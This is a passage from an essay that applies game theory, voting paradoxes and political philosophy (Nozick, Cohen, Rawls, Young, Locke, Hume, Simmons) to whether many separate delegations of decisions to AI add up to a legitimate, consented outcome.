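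Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that either view can hold, depending on the conditions. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary the severity of that catastrophe, the size of the leader's head start and the advantage of winning. When two states are nearly level and fear losing the race more than losing control of AI, they race. When they fear catastrophe more, their position can become a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other does too. If the leader would rather pause but the state behind sees a chance to overtake, reassuring the leader achieves nothing. They think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing as governments and the public take the risk more seriously.

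Even in a stag hunt, the players have to be able to check on one another. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Checking also costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a government will pay no more for verification than it gains from a joint pause compared with a joint race, which is 4 − 2 = 2 in the stag hunt above.

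The law can also make assurance difficult. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down and possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as further obstacles. Between states, an offer of restraint may itself look hostile. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

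Landemore and Tang are probably right that the race could be a stag hunt, but they haven't shown that it is one now. The executives' statements aren't enough to show this, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down and would gain by saying so. It would be better evidence if a company had the chance to pull ahead, saw that its rivals were holding back, and held back too.

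### Voting on the parts

The people in the earlier examples never vote together, but voting on each delegation doesn't guarantee a combined result they want either. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker showed in 1998 that a set of majority decisions can produce a combination that nobody voted for. Their smallest example, with three voters and three offices to fill, applies directly to the county. Ana, Ben and Cleo each want AI to make the decisions in two areas and people to keep making them in the third.

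| | Surgery | Credit | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | AI, 2–1 | AI, 2–1 | AI, 2–1 |

AI wins all three areas, although nobody voted for that combination. How bad this is depends on how the voters rank the possible combinations, which the ballots don't record. Brams and colleagues don't assume that the voters dislike the winning combination, and it could be everyone's second choice. But if all three residents care above all that people keep at least one area, their separate votes have produced the outcome each of them likes least. Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, trace such results to voters whose preference on one proposal depends on what happens to the others. Ana, for example, can't answer "yes, unless the other two pass" on a ballot with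 three separate questions.

Brams and colleagues found real cases of the milder sort. None of the roughly 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters whose ballots they used had backed the winning side on all 28 California propositions in 1990. That is unsurprising, since 28 yes-or-no questions allow 268 million combinations. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are stronger evidence. Fewer than 6% of voters supported the combination that won in the county (yes, no, yes), while 26% wanted all three and 25% wanted none. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American trade agreement, though only 18% of members voted for both.

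One remedy is to vote on the areas in turn and announce each result before the next vote. Ana and Ben vote to delegate surgery to AI, and Ana and Cleo vote to delegate credit decisions. Both proposals pass. When housing comes up, everyone knows that a yes would leave people in charge of none of the three areas. Ben and Cleo had wanted AI to handle housing, but they now join Ana in voting no, and the third proposal fails 3–0.

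The residents avoid the worst outcome, but the order of the votes decides which of them gets their favourite arrangement. If housing is voted on last, people keep making the housing decisions, as Ana prefers. Putting credit last gives Ben his favourite, and putting surgery last gives Cleo hers. Whoever writes the agenda can choose which area stays under human control without casting a vote. The residents can complicate this by voting with later votes in mind. If Cleo would rather keep people in credit than in housing, she might vote against AI in credit because she expects AI to be approved for housing afterwards.

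In *A problem with referendums*, Lacy and Niou (2000) find more generally that voting in sequence rules out a result that everyone ranks below all the others, though not results that are nearly as bad. They think legislatures are better suited than referendums to voting this way. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) study voters who know one another's preferences and plan ahead. They prove that when a large enough electorate votes on ten yes-or-no issues, it can end up with a combination of decisions that every voter ranks below 969 of the other 1,023. They constructed this example as a worst case, so it isn't an estimate of how often voting goes wrong.

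For organisations that delegate to AI, the useful part of the remedy is the information. The housing office can't take account of the hospital's and the bank's decisions unless it knows about them, and it could learn about them from a public list like the US government's AI inventory. Even if a system works well in housing, the office would also need permission to refuse it because of what has happened in surgery and credit, and few agencies have a mandate that broad.

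### Why refusing gets harder

In the residents' last vote, saying no carried no extra burden. In practice, each delegation can make the next one harder to refuse. Economists call this *lock-in* when it leaves people with little real choice.

Suppose each of the county's organisations values having people make its decisions at 3, and delegates to AI only if that would save it more than 3. AI would save the hospital 5, the bank 4 and the housing office 2, so the housing office at first refuses. But each delegation elsewhere adds 0.75 to what the office would save by delegating, because the other organisations start sending records in a form that suits software, and experienced caseworkers become harder to find as fewer employers train them. After the hospital and the bank delegate, the office would save 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so its director approves the delegation. She values human decisions as much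 as before and her approval is proper, but she wouldn't have given it if the other two hadn't delegated first.

The hospital or the bank may not have thought about this when it made its own choice. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe automation as costly to set up and largely irreversible, so rivals can't undo it by retaliating later. They also note that a firm loses market share if it delays while its rivals automate. Poorer British universities felt a similar pressure from their richer rivals before the research assessment.

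Approvals also tend to last longer than refusals. A director who refuses a proposal this year will probably face it again in the next budget, when the product is better and refusing has greater disadvantages. If she approves it, she may lose the staff who knew how to do the work. Her organisation keeps the legal right to take the decisions back, but its practical ability to do so, or *revocability*, shrinks. Even if each proposal had only a modest chance of approval, a long series of them would tend to move control towards AI.

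A rising cost of refusal isn't always a sign of harm. An office that resisted the telephone in 1900 would have found it harder to do without one every year, mostly because telephones became more useful as more people had them. The housing office may likewise sign because shared records have improved the AI system, and then it has gained something. But it may also sign because the human alternative has decayed, and then it could be worse off than before anyone delegated. Its accounts would show the same saving of 3.5 in both cases.

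Lock-in also weakens the remedy of voting in turn. Ana, Ben and Cleo can protect the last area only while it is still practical to do so. If the caseworkers have already gone when housing comes to a vote, the three may sincerely prefer AI to the remaining alternatives and vote for it there too.

### What the models leave out

Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on all three areas, but most delegations have no such shared electorate. A hospital board, a bank's shareholders, a housing office and an air force in another country all answer to different people. The voting example shows that majority decisions can produce an unwanted combined result even when the same people make all of them, which is a more favourable arrangement than the real one. It doesn't show how often this happens when separate groups make the decisions.

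The harm in these models is also an assumption. The ten firms lose because each delegation costs everyone 1, and the residents lose because they rank AI in all three areas last. A payoff table can't show whether people really would pay to keep loan officers, or mind a county run by good software. Answering that takes evidence about people's opinions and experience. If each delegation instead benefited all ten firms by 1, the danger would be too little delegation rather than too much. If delegating then cost a firm 3 to set up, none would do it, though each would gain 7 if all did.

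A result can also be welcome without being planned. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a merchant who pursues his own profit often serves the public better than if he had meant to, promoting "an end which was no part of his intention". Friedrich Hayek gave a reason in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why or asking anyone's permission. No planner could gather all that they know about their own circumstances. On this view, the separate decisions of the hospital and the bank may produce a better division of work between people and AI than any committee could design, and the fact that nobody chose it would not be an objection.

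But Hayek's tin users had a price to guide them, and no market prices the share of a county's decisions that people still make. The bank pays for its software and staff but not for any loss that residents feel when the last human decision-maker goes. Hayek's argument is strongest where organisations can see how their choices affect others and can reverse a bad one, and weaker where the loss is unpriced or the old skills have disappeared. A collective body that tried to correct this would face his other objection, that it knows less about surgery than the hospital does. It might also find that residents wanted more delegation than they had.

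## If every delegation was rightful, is the result rightful too?

Hayek defended unplanned outcomes largely by their results. A defender of the county's arrangement could leave results aside and say that the hospital, the bank and the housing office each had the right to delegate, so what they produced together is rightful whether or not it turns out well. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

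1. Before the delegations, everyone rightfully held whatever control they had.
2. Each organisation had authority over its own activity.
3. Each organisation freely consented to its own delegation.
4. "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just."
5. Therefore the combined outcome is rightful.

The fourth premise is a sentence from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974). In that book, the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the only state that respects individual rights is a minimal one, limited to protecting people from force, theft and fraud and enforcing their contracts. The sentence comes from the chapter *Distributive Justice*, which is about property. Nozick argued there that people are entitled to what they fairly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what an entitled owner gave or sold them. He concluded that if each person's holdings are just,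 the whole distribution is just too, and nobody needs to inspect it separately.

Nozick compared just transfers to valid rules of inference, which lead from true premises only to true conclusions, however many steps there are. He also pointed out that the comparison fails in one respect, because the just steps must actually have happened. A conclusion is true if someone could deduce it from true premises, but a thief isn't entitled to his loot just because his victims could have given it to him. So the housing software that started sorting applications after an update, without anyone at the office deciding that it should, fails this test even if the director would have approved it.

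A longer series of delegations is also more likely to include one that wasn't rightful. If each of a hundred delegations has an independent 99% chance of being rightful, the chance that all of them are is only about 37%. One wrongful delegation doesn't necessarily invalidate the others, and Nozick had a separate principle for correcting past wrongs, though he admitted that he knew of no thorough account of how to apply it.

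### Wilt Chamberlain and the protection firms

Nozick's best-known example starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is just. Suppose everyone has $10,000. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people come during the season, so he receives $250,000. Leaving aside the rest of the ticket price, a fan who came once now has $9,999.75, Chamberlain has $260,000, and a woman who never watches basketball still has $10,000.

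The distribution is no longer equal, and Nozick asks who could complain. The fans spent their own money on something they wanted. The woman who stayed at home still has what she had before. If the first distribution was just, and people were free to spend their shares, he sees no reason to call the second one unjust.

The county's hospital, bank and housing office are in the fans' position. Each hands over a little control, and AI systems end up with a lot of it. The comparison is imperfect because the AI systems don't own anything, and the organisations keep the legal right to take back the decisions they delegated. That right may help the defender, since the fans can't ask for their quarters back.

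Another story in the book is closer to the county's case because it concerns power. People without a government form groups to protect one another, and firms begin to sell protection. Customers want the strongest firm on their side, so one firm comes to dominate each territory. It stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights by methods it considers too risky, and compensates them by protecting them too. The firm is now a minimal state, though its customers only wanted protection and nobody planned a government or voted for one. Nozick thought this showed that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and that Locke had been wrong to think a state needed a social contract.

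If even a monopoly on force can be rightful without collective consent, then automated housing decisions presumably can be too. But the firm has to compensate outsiders, so Nozick didn't think its customers' consent settled the matter for everyone else. Some libertarians reject this part of his theory. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) defends the basketball argument but doesn't follow Nozick in rejecting free-market anarchism.

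### What the woman at home lost

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977. He argued that the deal can reduce the value of what outsiders hold, because that value depends on what everyone else has. Suppose the only house on the lake comes up for auction. When everyone had $10,000, the woman who stayed at home could bid as much as anybody. Now Chamberlain can offer $10,001, so she has no chance of getting the house even though she has the same money as before. Cohen worried even more about power, because someone rich enough can shape the choices open to other people.

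Control over decisions similarly depends on other people's shares. A resident who never borrows money or applies for a public flat loses nothing directly when the bank and the housing office delegate their decisions to AI. But she now lives in a county where no person makes those decisions, and if her case ever fits none of the usual categories, she may have nobody to persuade.

Cohen also doubted that the fans had chosen the new distribution. They chose to pay a quarter to watch basketball, and some might have objected if they had known how much power they were creating. He therefore considered a stricter principle, under which a result is just if everyone involved would still have agreed after learning what their dealings would lead to. But knowledge alone wouldn't help the fans much, because a fan who foresees the result also knows that keeping her own quarter won't prevent it. A firm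 in the ten-firm game is in the same position. Cohen proposed a democratically approved tax that keeps differences in wealth within limits, so that people can trade without worrying about the combined effect of their trades.

He later described a case in which the result is wrong though nobody acts unjustly. A rolling pin rolls out of its owner's door and down the hill into the house of a neighbour, who keeps it because he honestly mistakes it for one he had lost. Nozick could answer that his principle doesn't cover accidents. That answer creates a problem for the county's defender, because many effects of delegation are accidents in this sense. The hospital consents to buying software, but nobody consents to the shortage of trained caseworkers that follows.

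### Does being affected give you a say?

Cohen showed that exchanges affect third parties, but he still needed to show that these effects wrong anybody, because almost everything people do affects someone else. Nozick had dealt with this in a passage headed "Having a say over what affects you". If four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The members of an orchestra may depend on a famous conductor for their living, but they have no right to decide whether he retires. On this view, the resident who regrets the loss of human decision-makers is affected but not wronged, like a disappointed suitor.

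Nozick would also have disliked the phrase "humanity never chose it". He wrote that there is no "social entity" that makes sacrifices for its own good, only individual people with their own lives. Dean Ball similarly doubts that there is any "we" who decides where technology goes. But Nozick was attacking utilitarians, who would accept a loss to one person for a larger gain to others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in any such entity. A critic of the county's arrangement doesn't have to either, because the resident and her neighbours can each complain on their own behalf.

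The marriage example works because the woman plainly has the right to decide whom she marries. It is much less clear that the housing office's director has the right to decide who, or what, will allocate the county's flats.

Nozick himself put a limit on what property rights may add up to, although his theory mostly does without conditions on the total. Nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. Owners also may not get round this by combining holdings that were each acceptable, because every title carries the same condition. The limit is crossed only if others are left worse off than if nobody had ever been able to own such things, and Nozick expected it to matter rarely.

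### How fair deals can spoil later ones

Nozick's book was largely an answer to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Rawls replied in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977). By the "basic structure" he meant the way a society's main institutions fit together into one system, assign people their basic rights and divide the advantages of cooperation. He accepted that each deal between two people might look free and fair, but argued that its fairness depends on conditions neither controls, such as whether each has alternatives and whether one is far more powerful. Many fair deals can gradually change those conditions, so later deals on the same terms may be unfair.

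The yard-sale model, a coin-tossing game from economics, illustrates how this happens. Two players start with 100 each. In every round they toss a fair coin for a fifth of whatever the poorer player has. After the first round they have 120 and 80, so the next stake is 16. If the first-round loser wins the second, they have 104 and 96, so they are still unequal after one win each. Over enough rounds, nearly all the money goes to one player. Every toss was fair, and both players agreed to every one. Nozick lists gambling wins among the ordinary ways to get money, so on his theory the final distribution is just. Rawls could reply that a player with 1 can't bargain as an equal with a player who has 199, even if they sign the same sort of contract as at the start.

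The county's delegations can differ in this way too. The hospital delegated while it still had staff who could do the work, so it could have refused. By the time the housing office decided, other organisations' choices had made it harder to refuse. The third premise, that each organisation freely consented, may therefore be true of the hospital but doubtful for the housing office, though neither is to blame.

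Rawls didn't expect individuals to prevent this, because they can't see the overall effect of their dealings and any rules they follow need to be simple. He wanted other institutions, such as taxes on income and inheritance, to maintain fair background conditions, which he thought would take continual adjustment. People could then pursue their own aims without calculating what everyone's choices add up to. In the county, the hospital could focus on surgery while someone else monitored how much was being delegated overall.

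### The cost of policing the total

Nozick thought this kind of correction would never end. To keep an equal distribution, the government would have to stop people from paying Chamberlain or keep taking the money back. He called taxing earnings from labour "on a par with forced labor". The government couldn't rely on people to preserve the pattern voluntarily either, because they would all have to want to, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate with strangers.

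The same worry applies to AI. If officials had to check every use of software against the county's total use, they might forbid a self-employed accountant to automate her invoices because the bank had automated its loans, and few people would think that made the county more self-governing.

However, how much interference a rule needs depends on the pattern it protects. Exact equality is broken as soon as someone spends a quarter. A rule that people must keep making the decisions in at least one of the county's three areas is far looser, because it forbids only one of the eight ways to divide the areas between people and AI. The first two delegations would go ahead, but the third would be refused. The third organisation could fairly object that it was refused only because it came last, so the county would need some way to share that burden. Still, the rule requires only one intervention and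 doesn't take away anyone's wages.

Nozick's point about ignorance is also a problem for his own side. If nobody can tell which of their actions will upset a pattern, people who upset it haven't knowingly chosen the new one. So no one can defend the combined outcome by saying that the people who delegated wanted it. Nozick's argument can still succeed, because he thinks consent to each step is enough.

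### Injustice without a wrongdoer

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went further than Rawls. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she described a single mother called Sandy. A developer buys the building where Sandy rents, and she has to move. She can't afford anything near her job at a suburban shopping centre, so she spends her savings on a car that will let her live further out. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she and her two children face homelessness. Young supposes that everyone Sandy deals with is decent to her and obeys the law.

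Young argued that Sandy still suffers an injustice, because ordinary choices by landlords, developers, planners and home buyers have put many people in her position. Her term for this is *structural injustice*, which occurs when social processes expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others more power or opportunity. If she is right, steps that are each just can lead to an unjust result, so the fourth premise does not hold in general.

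Hayek would have rejected the word "injustice" here. He thought only conduct can be just or unjust, and that a result nobody designed can be unfortunate but can't wrong anyone. Young could answer that a housing market, unlike the weather, consists of things people do, and they can agree to do them differently. She didn't want to blame the individuals, but she thought everyone who contributes to a structure shares a responsibility to help change it, especially those who have the power to do so or who benefit from it.

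The hospital's board would then owe nobody an apology for its delegation, but it would have reason to work with the bank and the housing office to address the outcome the three produced together. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that people who ignore such a responsibility for long enough deserve blame. Her objection seems right for an organisation that can read about the combined outcome in a public inventory every year and does nothing.

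Some combined outcomes that lacked collective consent would pass Young's test. If the county's software treated residents well and they could easily challenge its decisions, it might not threaten anyone with deprivation, and whether it dominated them would be debatable. Anyone who objected even then would have to appeal to a right to take part in governing the county.

### Owners and officials

An official can be entitled to make a decision without being entitled to delegate it. A basketball fan may do whatever she likes with her quarter, but the housing office holds its powers for the public and for a particular purpose. John Locke, whose theory of natural rights Nozick built on, likewise argued that legislatures may not hand their power to make laws to anyone else, because the people gave that power to them.

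The second premise, that each organisation had authority over its own activity, therefore covers two kinds of authority. A translator who lets AI write her first drafts is using her own authority. A benefits agency that lets AI settle claims is using authority that claimants and other citizens have entrusted to it, and has to show that this authority extends to using AI in that way.

Engin and colleagues, whose paper discussed AI in the British research assessment, want every exercise of public authority to be traceable through an unbroken chain to the people it represents. They point out that the chain can also run through the wrong body. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices, including the AI systems those services use. They conclude that authority over such a system doesn't come through the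 government with the democratic mandate for health care. This seems too strong, since a Scottish health board that uses the system still answers to Scottish ministers, although those ministers didn't write the safety rules the system must meet.

### The accumulation argument

Engin and colleagues argue that a pattern of automated decisions can lack legitimacy even when the government agency has proper authority and a person can explain and correct each decision. A welfare system may make decisions that claimants can contest one by one, yet disadvantage a group of them in a way visible only in the totals. A policing system that learns from its own output may keep sending officers to the same districts for years. Recommender systems may slowly narrow the information that citizens share when they argue about politics. Nobody intended these effects, and an appeal against one decision doesn't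 address them. Engin and colleagues call this the *accumulation argument*.

Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant one time in five, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. Then they all buy the same screening system, which wrongly rejects only one good applicant in ten. Each employer now makes half as many errors, but they all make the same ones, so one good applicant in ten can't get a job with any of them. Computer scientists call this dependence on a single system *algorithmic monoculture*. The contrast would be smaller in real life, because human recruiters share prejudices and employers can set up the same software differently.

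Any of the ten employers could show the applicant that its new system is better than its old methods, but none can explain why all ten should reject her. Nozick would reply that no employer owed her a job, so ten rejections wrong her no more than one does. That reply is plausible for small private firms, but it fails if the ten are departments of one government, which owes its citizens fair consideration and can't meet that duty by looking at one department at a time.

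Engin and colleagues connect this argument to a broader idea, the *non-delegable core*. They hold that a person must actually make certain government decisions, however well an AI system would make them, because an AI system can't bear responsibility. The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which progressively removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt isn't a counterexample to Nozick, though, because its individual steps were themselves wrongful.

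The *aggregate* non-delegable core is meant for cases where each step is acceptable on its own. A decision to remove or demote one social media post rarely needs a senior official, but millions of such decisions can affect a country's ability to argue and govern itself. Engin and colleagues say that this combined effect can't be delegated either. Nobody delegates a combined effect as such, so they mean that some human institution must remain responsible for it and be able to see and correct it.

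### Correction or consent?

Suppose the county sets up such a monitor, and it finds that the bank's software turns down people from one estate twice as often as equally creditworthy people elsewhere. It orders the bank to fix this under a law against discrimination. It then reports that people no longer make the decisions in any of the three areas. No law specifies how many areas people should keep control of, so the monitor can't tell whether this is an error. Someone has to choose a limit, and if the monitor does so itself, it makes the collective decision for the residents without asking them.

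Engin and colleagues list four requirements for legitimate authority: an accountable person or institution, a traceable chain of authority, the consent of those subject to it, and *revisability*, meaning that people can contest decisions and get errors corrected. A monitor supplies revisability, and also accountability if someone can overrule or dismiss its head. It doesn't by itself supply consent, which they regard as the source of legitimate authority. Consent, in their account, requires that people can understand and shape the arrangements they live under. Where people can't, Engin and colleagues see only "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives".

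Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, finds the same gap in the Oversight Board, a court-like body set up by Meta to review the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks such bodies can make those decisions less arbitrary and show how a company should use its power, but can't show why it should have that power at all. By "legitimacy" Abiri means that people accept a power as rightful, not that it is rightful, but his point holds in both senses. Even a perfectly fair appeals process for the county's loan software wouldn't mean that the residents had decided to have software make the loans.

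A monitor can be part of an arrangement that rests on consent. A legislature could set the limit for the monitor to enforce, or tell it to bring the matter back for a vote once AI handles more than a certain share of decisions. The consent would then come from the legislature, if it is entitled to give it. The monitor would keep that consent up to date, because residents who agreed to automate two areas might otherwise never hear about the third. Engin and colleagues remark that a parliament that checks only once a session is reviewing a historical record.

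The monitor would probably need AI to review so many decisions. Engin and colleagues allow this as long as people make the final judgements, and they rule out one AI system reviewing another with nobody responsible at the end. Even so, if officials look only at the patterns their software flags, the county has made a fourth delegation to AI, the task of monitoring the other three.

### Which premise fails?

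The argument holds in many cases. If translators, accountants and shopkeepers use AI for their own work, with real alternatives and no deception, the result can be rightful even if hardly anyone translates without AI afterwards. Customers who miss human translators have lost something they valued but had no claim to. Putting every such change to a vote would give each person a veto over how the others work.

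The second premise fails when a public body passes on a power it was entitled to use but not to delegate. A legislature can often fix this by giving permission, though permission for one agency is still only a local approval. The third fails when nobody made a choice, as with the software update, or when earlier delegations have left an organisation with no workable alternative. The first premise, about the starting point, deserves more attention than it gets. If a government had already shut people out of its decisions, automating those decisions properly doesn't make the result rightful.

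If the first three premises hold, the conclusion depends on the fourth, and on what people outside each deal were entitled to. Nozick's principle is plausible for basketball because the woman at home had a right only to her own $10,000, not to an equal distribution. It would be much less plausible if she also had a right that the transfers could together destroy. Many democrats believe that residents have such a right, to share in governing their county. One or two delegations don't take it away, but enough of them might, just as owners can together take over a desert's water without any of them taking the last water hole alone.

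A follower of Nozick could accept that reasoning and still deny that anyone has such a right, or say that residents keep it as long as they can vote to take the decisions back. The first reply is a disagreement about democracy, which neither side can settle by inspecting the approvals. The second depends on whether residents could still take the decisions back in practice.

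## Does using AI, or not objecting to it, count as consent?

Teslo finds it hard to see where most of humanity's consent to a handover "enters the picture". A defender could answer that people consent every day by using AI. More than a billion people use it, mostly by choice. They can close an account in a few minutes, while nobody can leave a government that easily, and a company that lost all its customers would have to change its plans. So perhaps nobody needs to ask the public about the combined outcome, because people have already consented to it by using AI.

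AI use is also spreading quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. At work, the share fell from 58% to 45%. With 38% still not using AI in everyday life, it's an exaggeration to say that hardly anyone refuses it, though many of these people may just have had no need for it.

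*Tacit consent* is agreement inferred from a person's conduct or silence. Philosophers often dismiss it as a basis for political authority, but Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to rescue it by defining it as the absence of active dissent. This definition helps the defender, who can point out that people in free countries may campaign against AI but most don't.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

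Philosophers have debated the same question about governments. John Locke held in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Hardly anyone had expressly agreed to the government they lived under, so, as a guide to Locke from Essential Scholars (2022) explains, most people must have consented by doing something that doesn't look like consent. Locke argued that people consent to obey the law by using what the government protects, whether they own land, take lodgings for a week or merely travel on the highway.

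David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that conduct can show consent only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man would drown if he left, so staying on board doesn't mean he accepts the captain's authority.

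Hume did allow one fairly good case of tacit consent, the foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. Someone who tries a chatbot, likes it and subscribes has consented to using it in much the same way. But when it comes to the combined outcome of many separate delegations to AI, she is more like a passenger who chose to board a ship for a trip round the harbour and then found it heading out to sea.

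A rarely quoted passage in the same essay is closer to the county's case. Hume imagined how the first chieftains gained power. A chief had no general agreement to rule and used his authority only as each emergency arose. People saw that this was useful, so he used it more often, until they acquiesced out of habit. Hume was willing to call this acquiescence voluntary, "and therefore precarious", since the chief still depended on persuading people. The county residents' acquiescence may be voluntary in the same sense, but only while they can still withdraw their support and have people make the decisions again.

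RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an American public that is anxious about AI but sees its expansion as all but inevitable. People who think AI will spread whatever they do don't imagine that the matter depends on their choice, so by Hume's test, using it isn't consent to its spread.

### When silence counts as agreement

Hume's test rules out a good deal, but people do sometimes consent by saying nothing. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Simmons thinks silence like this is as real a form of consent as shouting "aye", but only if it meets five conditions:

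1. The person knows what is happening and that it calls for her consent.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for her.

The last two conditions can be met even when objecting is unpleasant. A board member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes him nervous, or might not give him a lift to the station, has still consented, but he hasn't consented if the only way to object is to resign and forfeit his benefits.

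Consider three people in the county. Maya pays for a chatbot that helps her write letters. Tom processes insurance claims for an employer that requires him to use AI. Ruth doesn't use AI at all, but the housing office's software ranks her application for a flat. The table applies Simmons's conditions to each person's own encounter with AI. (Maya signs up rather than staying silent, so for her they are a test of whether she could have said no.)

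| Condition | Maya, a willing user | Tom, whose employer requires AI | Ruth, a non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it calls for consent | Yes | Doubtful, since he gets an instruction | No, and she may not know about the software |
| Has time to object and knows how | Yes, before she subscribes | Only if his employer consults staff | No, though she may be able to appeal against her ranking |
| Knows when the time ends | Yes | Only if his employer sets a date | No |
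| Can object easily | Yes, by not subscribing | Yes if he can ask for other work, no if he must resign | No, she would have to withdraw her application |
| Can object without severe harm | Yes | Depends on how easily he could find another job | No, if she needs the flat |

Maya has agreed to use the chatbot. Tom may have agreed to his employer's policy if he had a real chance to object, and Ruth hasn't agreed to anything. But none of them has agreed to AI making most of the important decisions in the county. Nobody asked for objections to that, so the first three conditions fail even for Maya. The third would be especially hard to meet, because there is no closing date for objections to the combined outcome. The organisations delegate one activity at a time, and the point where going back stops being practical may pass unnoticed.

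Cíbik's definition has a similar problem. If consent is the absence of active dissent, people need something to dissent from, and residents can hardly protest against the combined delegations to AI when nobody has added them up or announced the total.

### What a user agrees to

Simmons holds that people can consent only to what is theirs to allow. Maya can therefore let an AI system write her letters, but not rank Ruth's housing application, because that decision isn't hers. A billion users like Maya can't authorize the ranking either, unless they act through a procedure entitled to bind Ruth as well.

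Locke's own theory supports the same conclusion. He thought any number of people could set up a political society without asking others, because it "injures not the freedom of the rest", who stay as they were. Maya and her fellow users could make the same argument about their chatbots if Ruth stayed as she was. But once the housing office has let its caseworkers go, she can no longer put her case to a person, even if she has never used AI.

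Maya's chatbot subscription shows that she values the product, but it gives an observer almost no evidence of how much she values human control. A defender might say that purchases are better evidence of what people want than talk, because they cost money. But suppose the chatbot is worth 100 a year to Maya, and she would pay 1,000 a year to live in a world where people still make the important decisions. If she gives up the chatbot, the chance of such a world rises by perhaps one in a billion, since she is one user among a billion. That increase is worth only a millionth of a unit a year to her, so she keeps the chatbot. She would keep it unless human control were worth more than 100 billion a year to her.

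Simmons also discusses acts that "imply" consent without expressing it. An act can show that someone would have consented if asked. Whether Maya would have is a question of fact, and her subscription is poor evidence of it. An act can also be pointless for anyone not ready to consent, like giving speeches about how foolish it is to reject the government. Maya's subscription isn't pointless if she opposes a handover, because the chatbot writes equally good letters whoever allocates the county's flats. Finally, an act can bind a person as if she had consented, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's decisions. Fairness may oblige Maya to follow the service's rules, but that gives nobody a right to decide Ruth's case.

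Ruth might get a flat sooner because of the software, but even that wouldn't bind her, since Simmons distinguishes between receiving a benefit and accepting one. If a stranger mows your lawn while you're away, you have received a benefit, but you accept it only if he asks first and you say yes.

### When opting out becomes expensive

Tom's position shows why it matters when someone agreed. Suppose his office has twenty clerks, who each handle 40 claims a day by hand or 60 with AI, and at first the employer lets them choose. When two of them use AI, the office average is 42, so a clerk who works by hand is only 2 below it. When eighteen use it, the average is 58 and the same clerk is 18 below, though his work hasn't changed. If the employer judges staff against the average, Tom may decide to use AI before any rule requires it, and to an observer his decision would look the same as that of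 a colleague who enjoys the software.

Some philosophers would still call his choice voluntary. Simmons quotes Joseph Tussman, who thought that staying in a country could be a sign of consent if people were formally given the choice to stay or emigrate. Tussman said that people who find emigration too unpleasant to count as an alternative "confuse convenience with necessity". Simmons doubted this, because most people care above all about home, family and friends, and can't take them along. Tussman's remark seems fair about Maya, who could write her own letters. It is harder to apply to Tom, who might find another job easily or might have to move away, and it doesn't apply to Ruth, because no other office in the county allocates public flats.

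Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, gives the defender a more modest version of the claim. He replies to Simmons by reading Locke as a lawyer might, treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which can be overturned by evidence. On this reading, wide use of AI could create a presumption that people accept where it leads, and evidence of what they actually think would matter a good deal.

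### What people told pollsters

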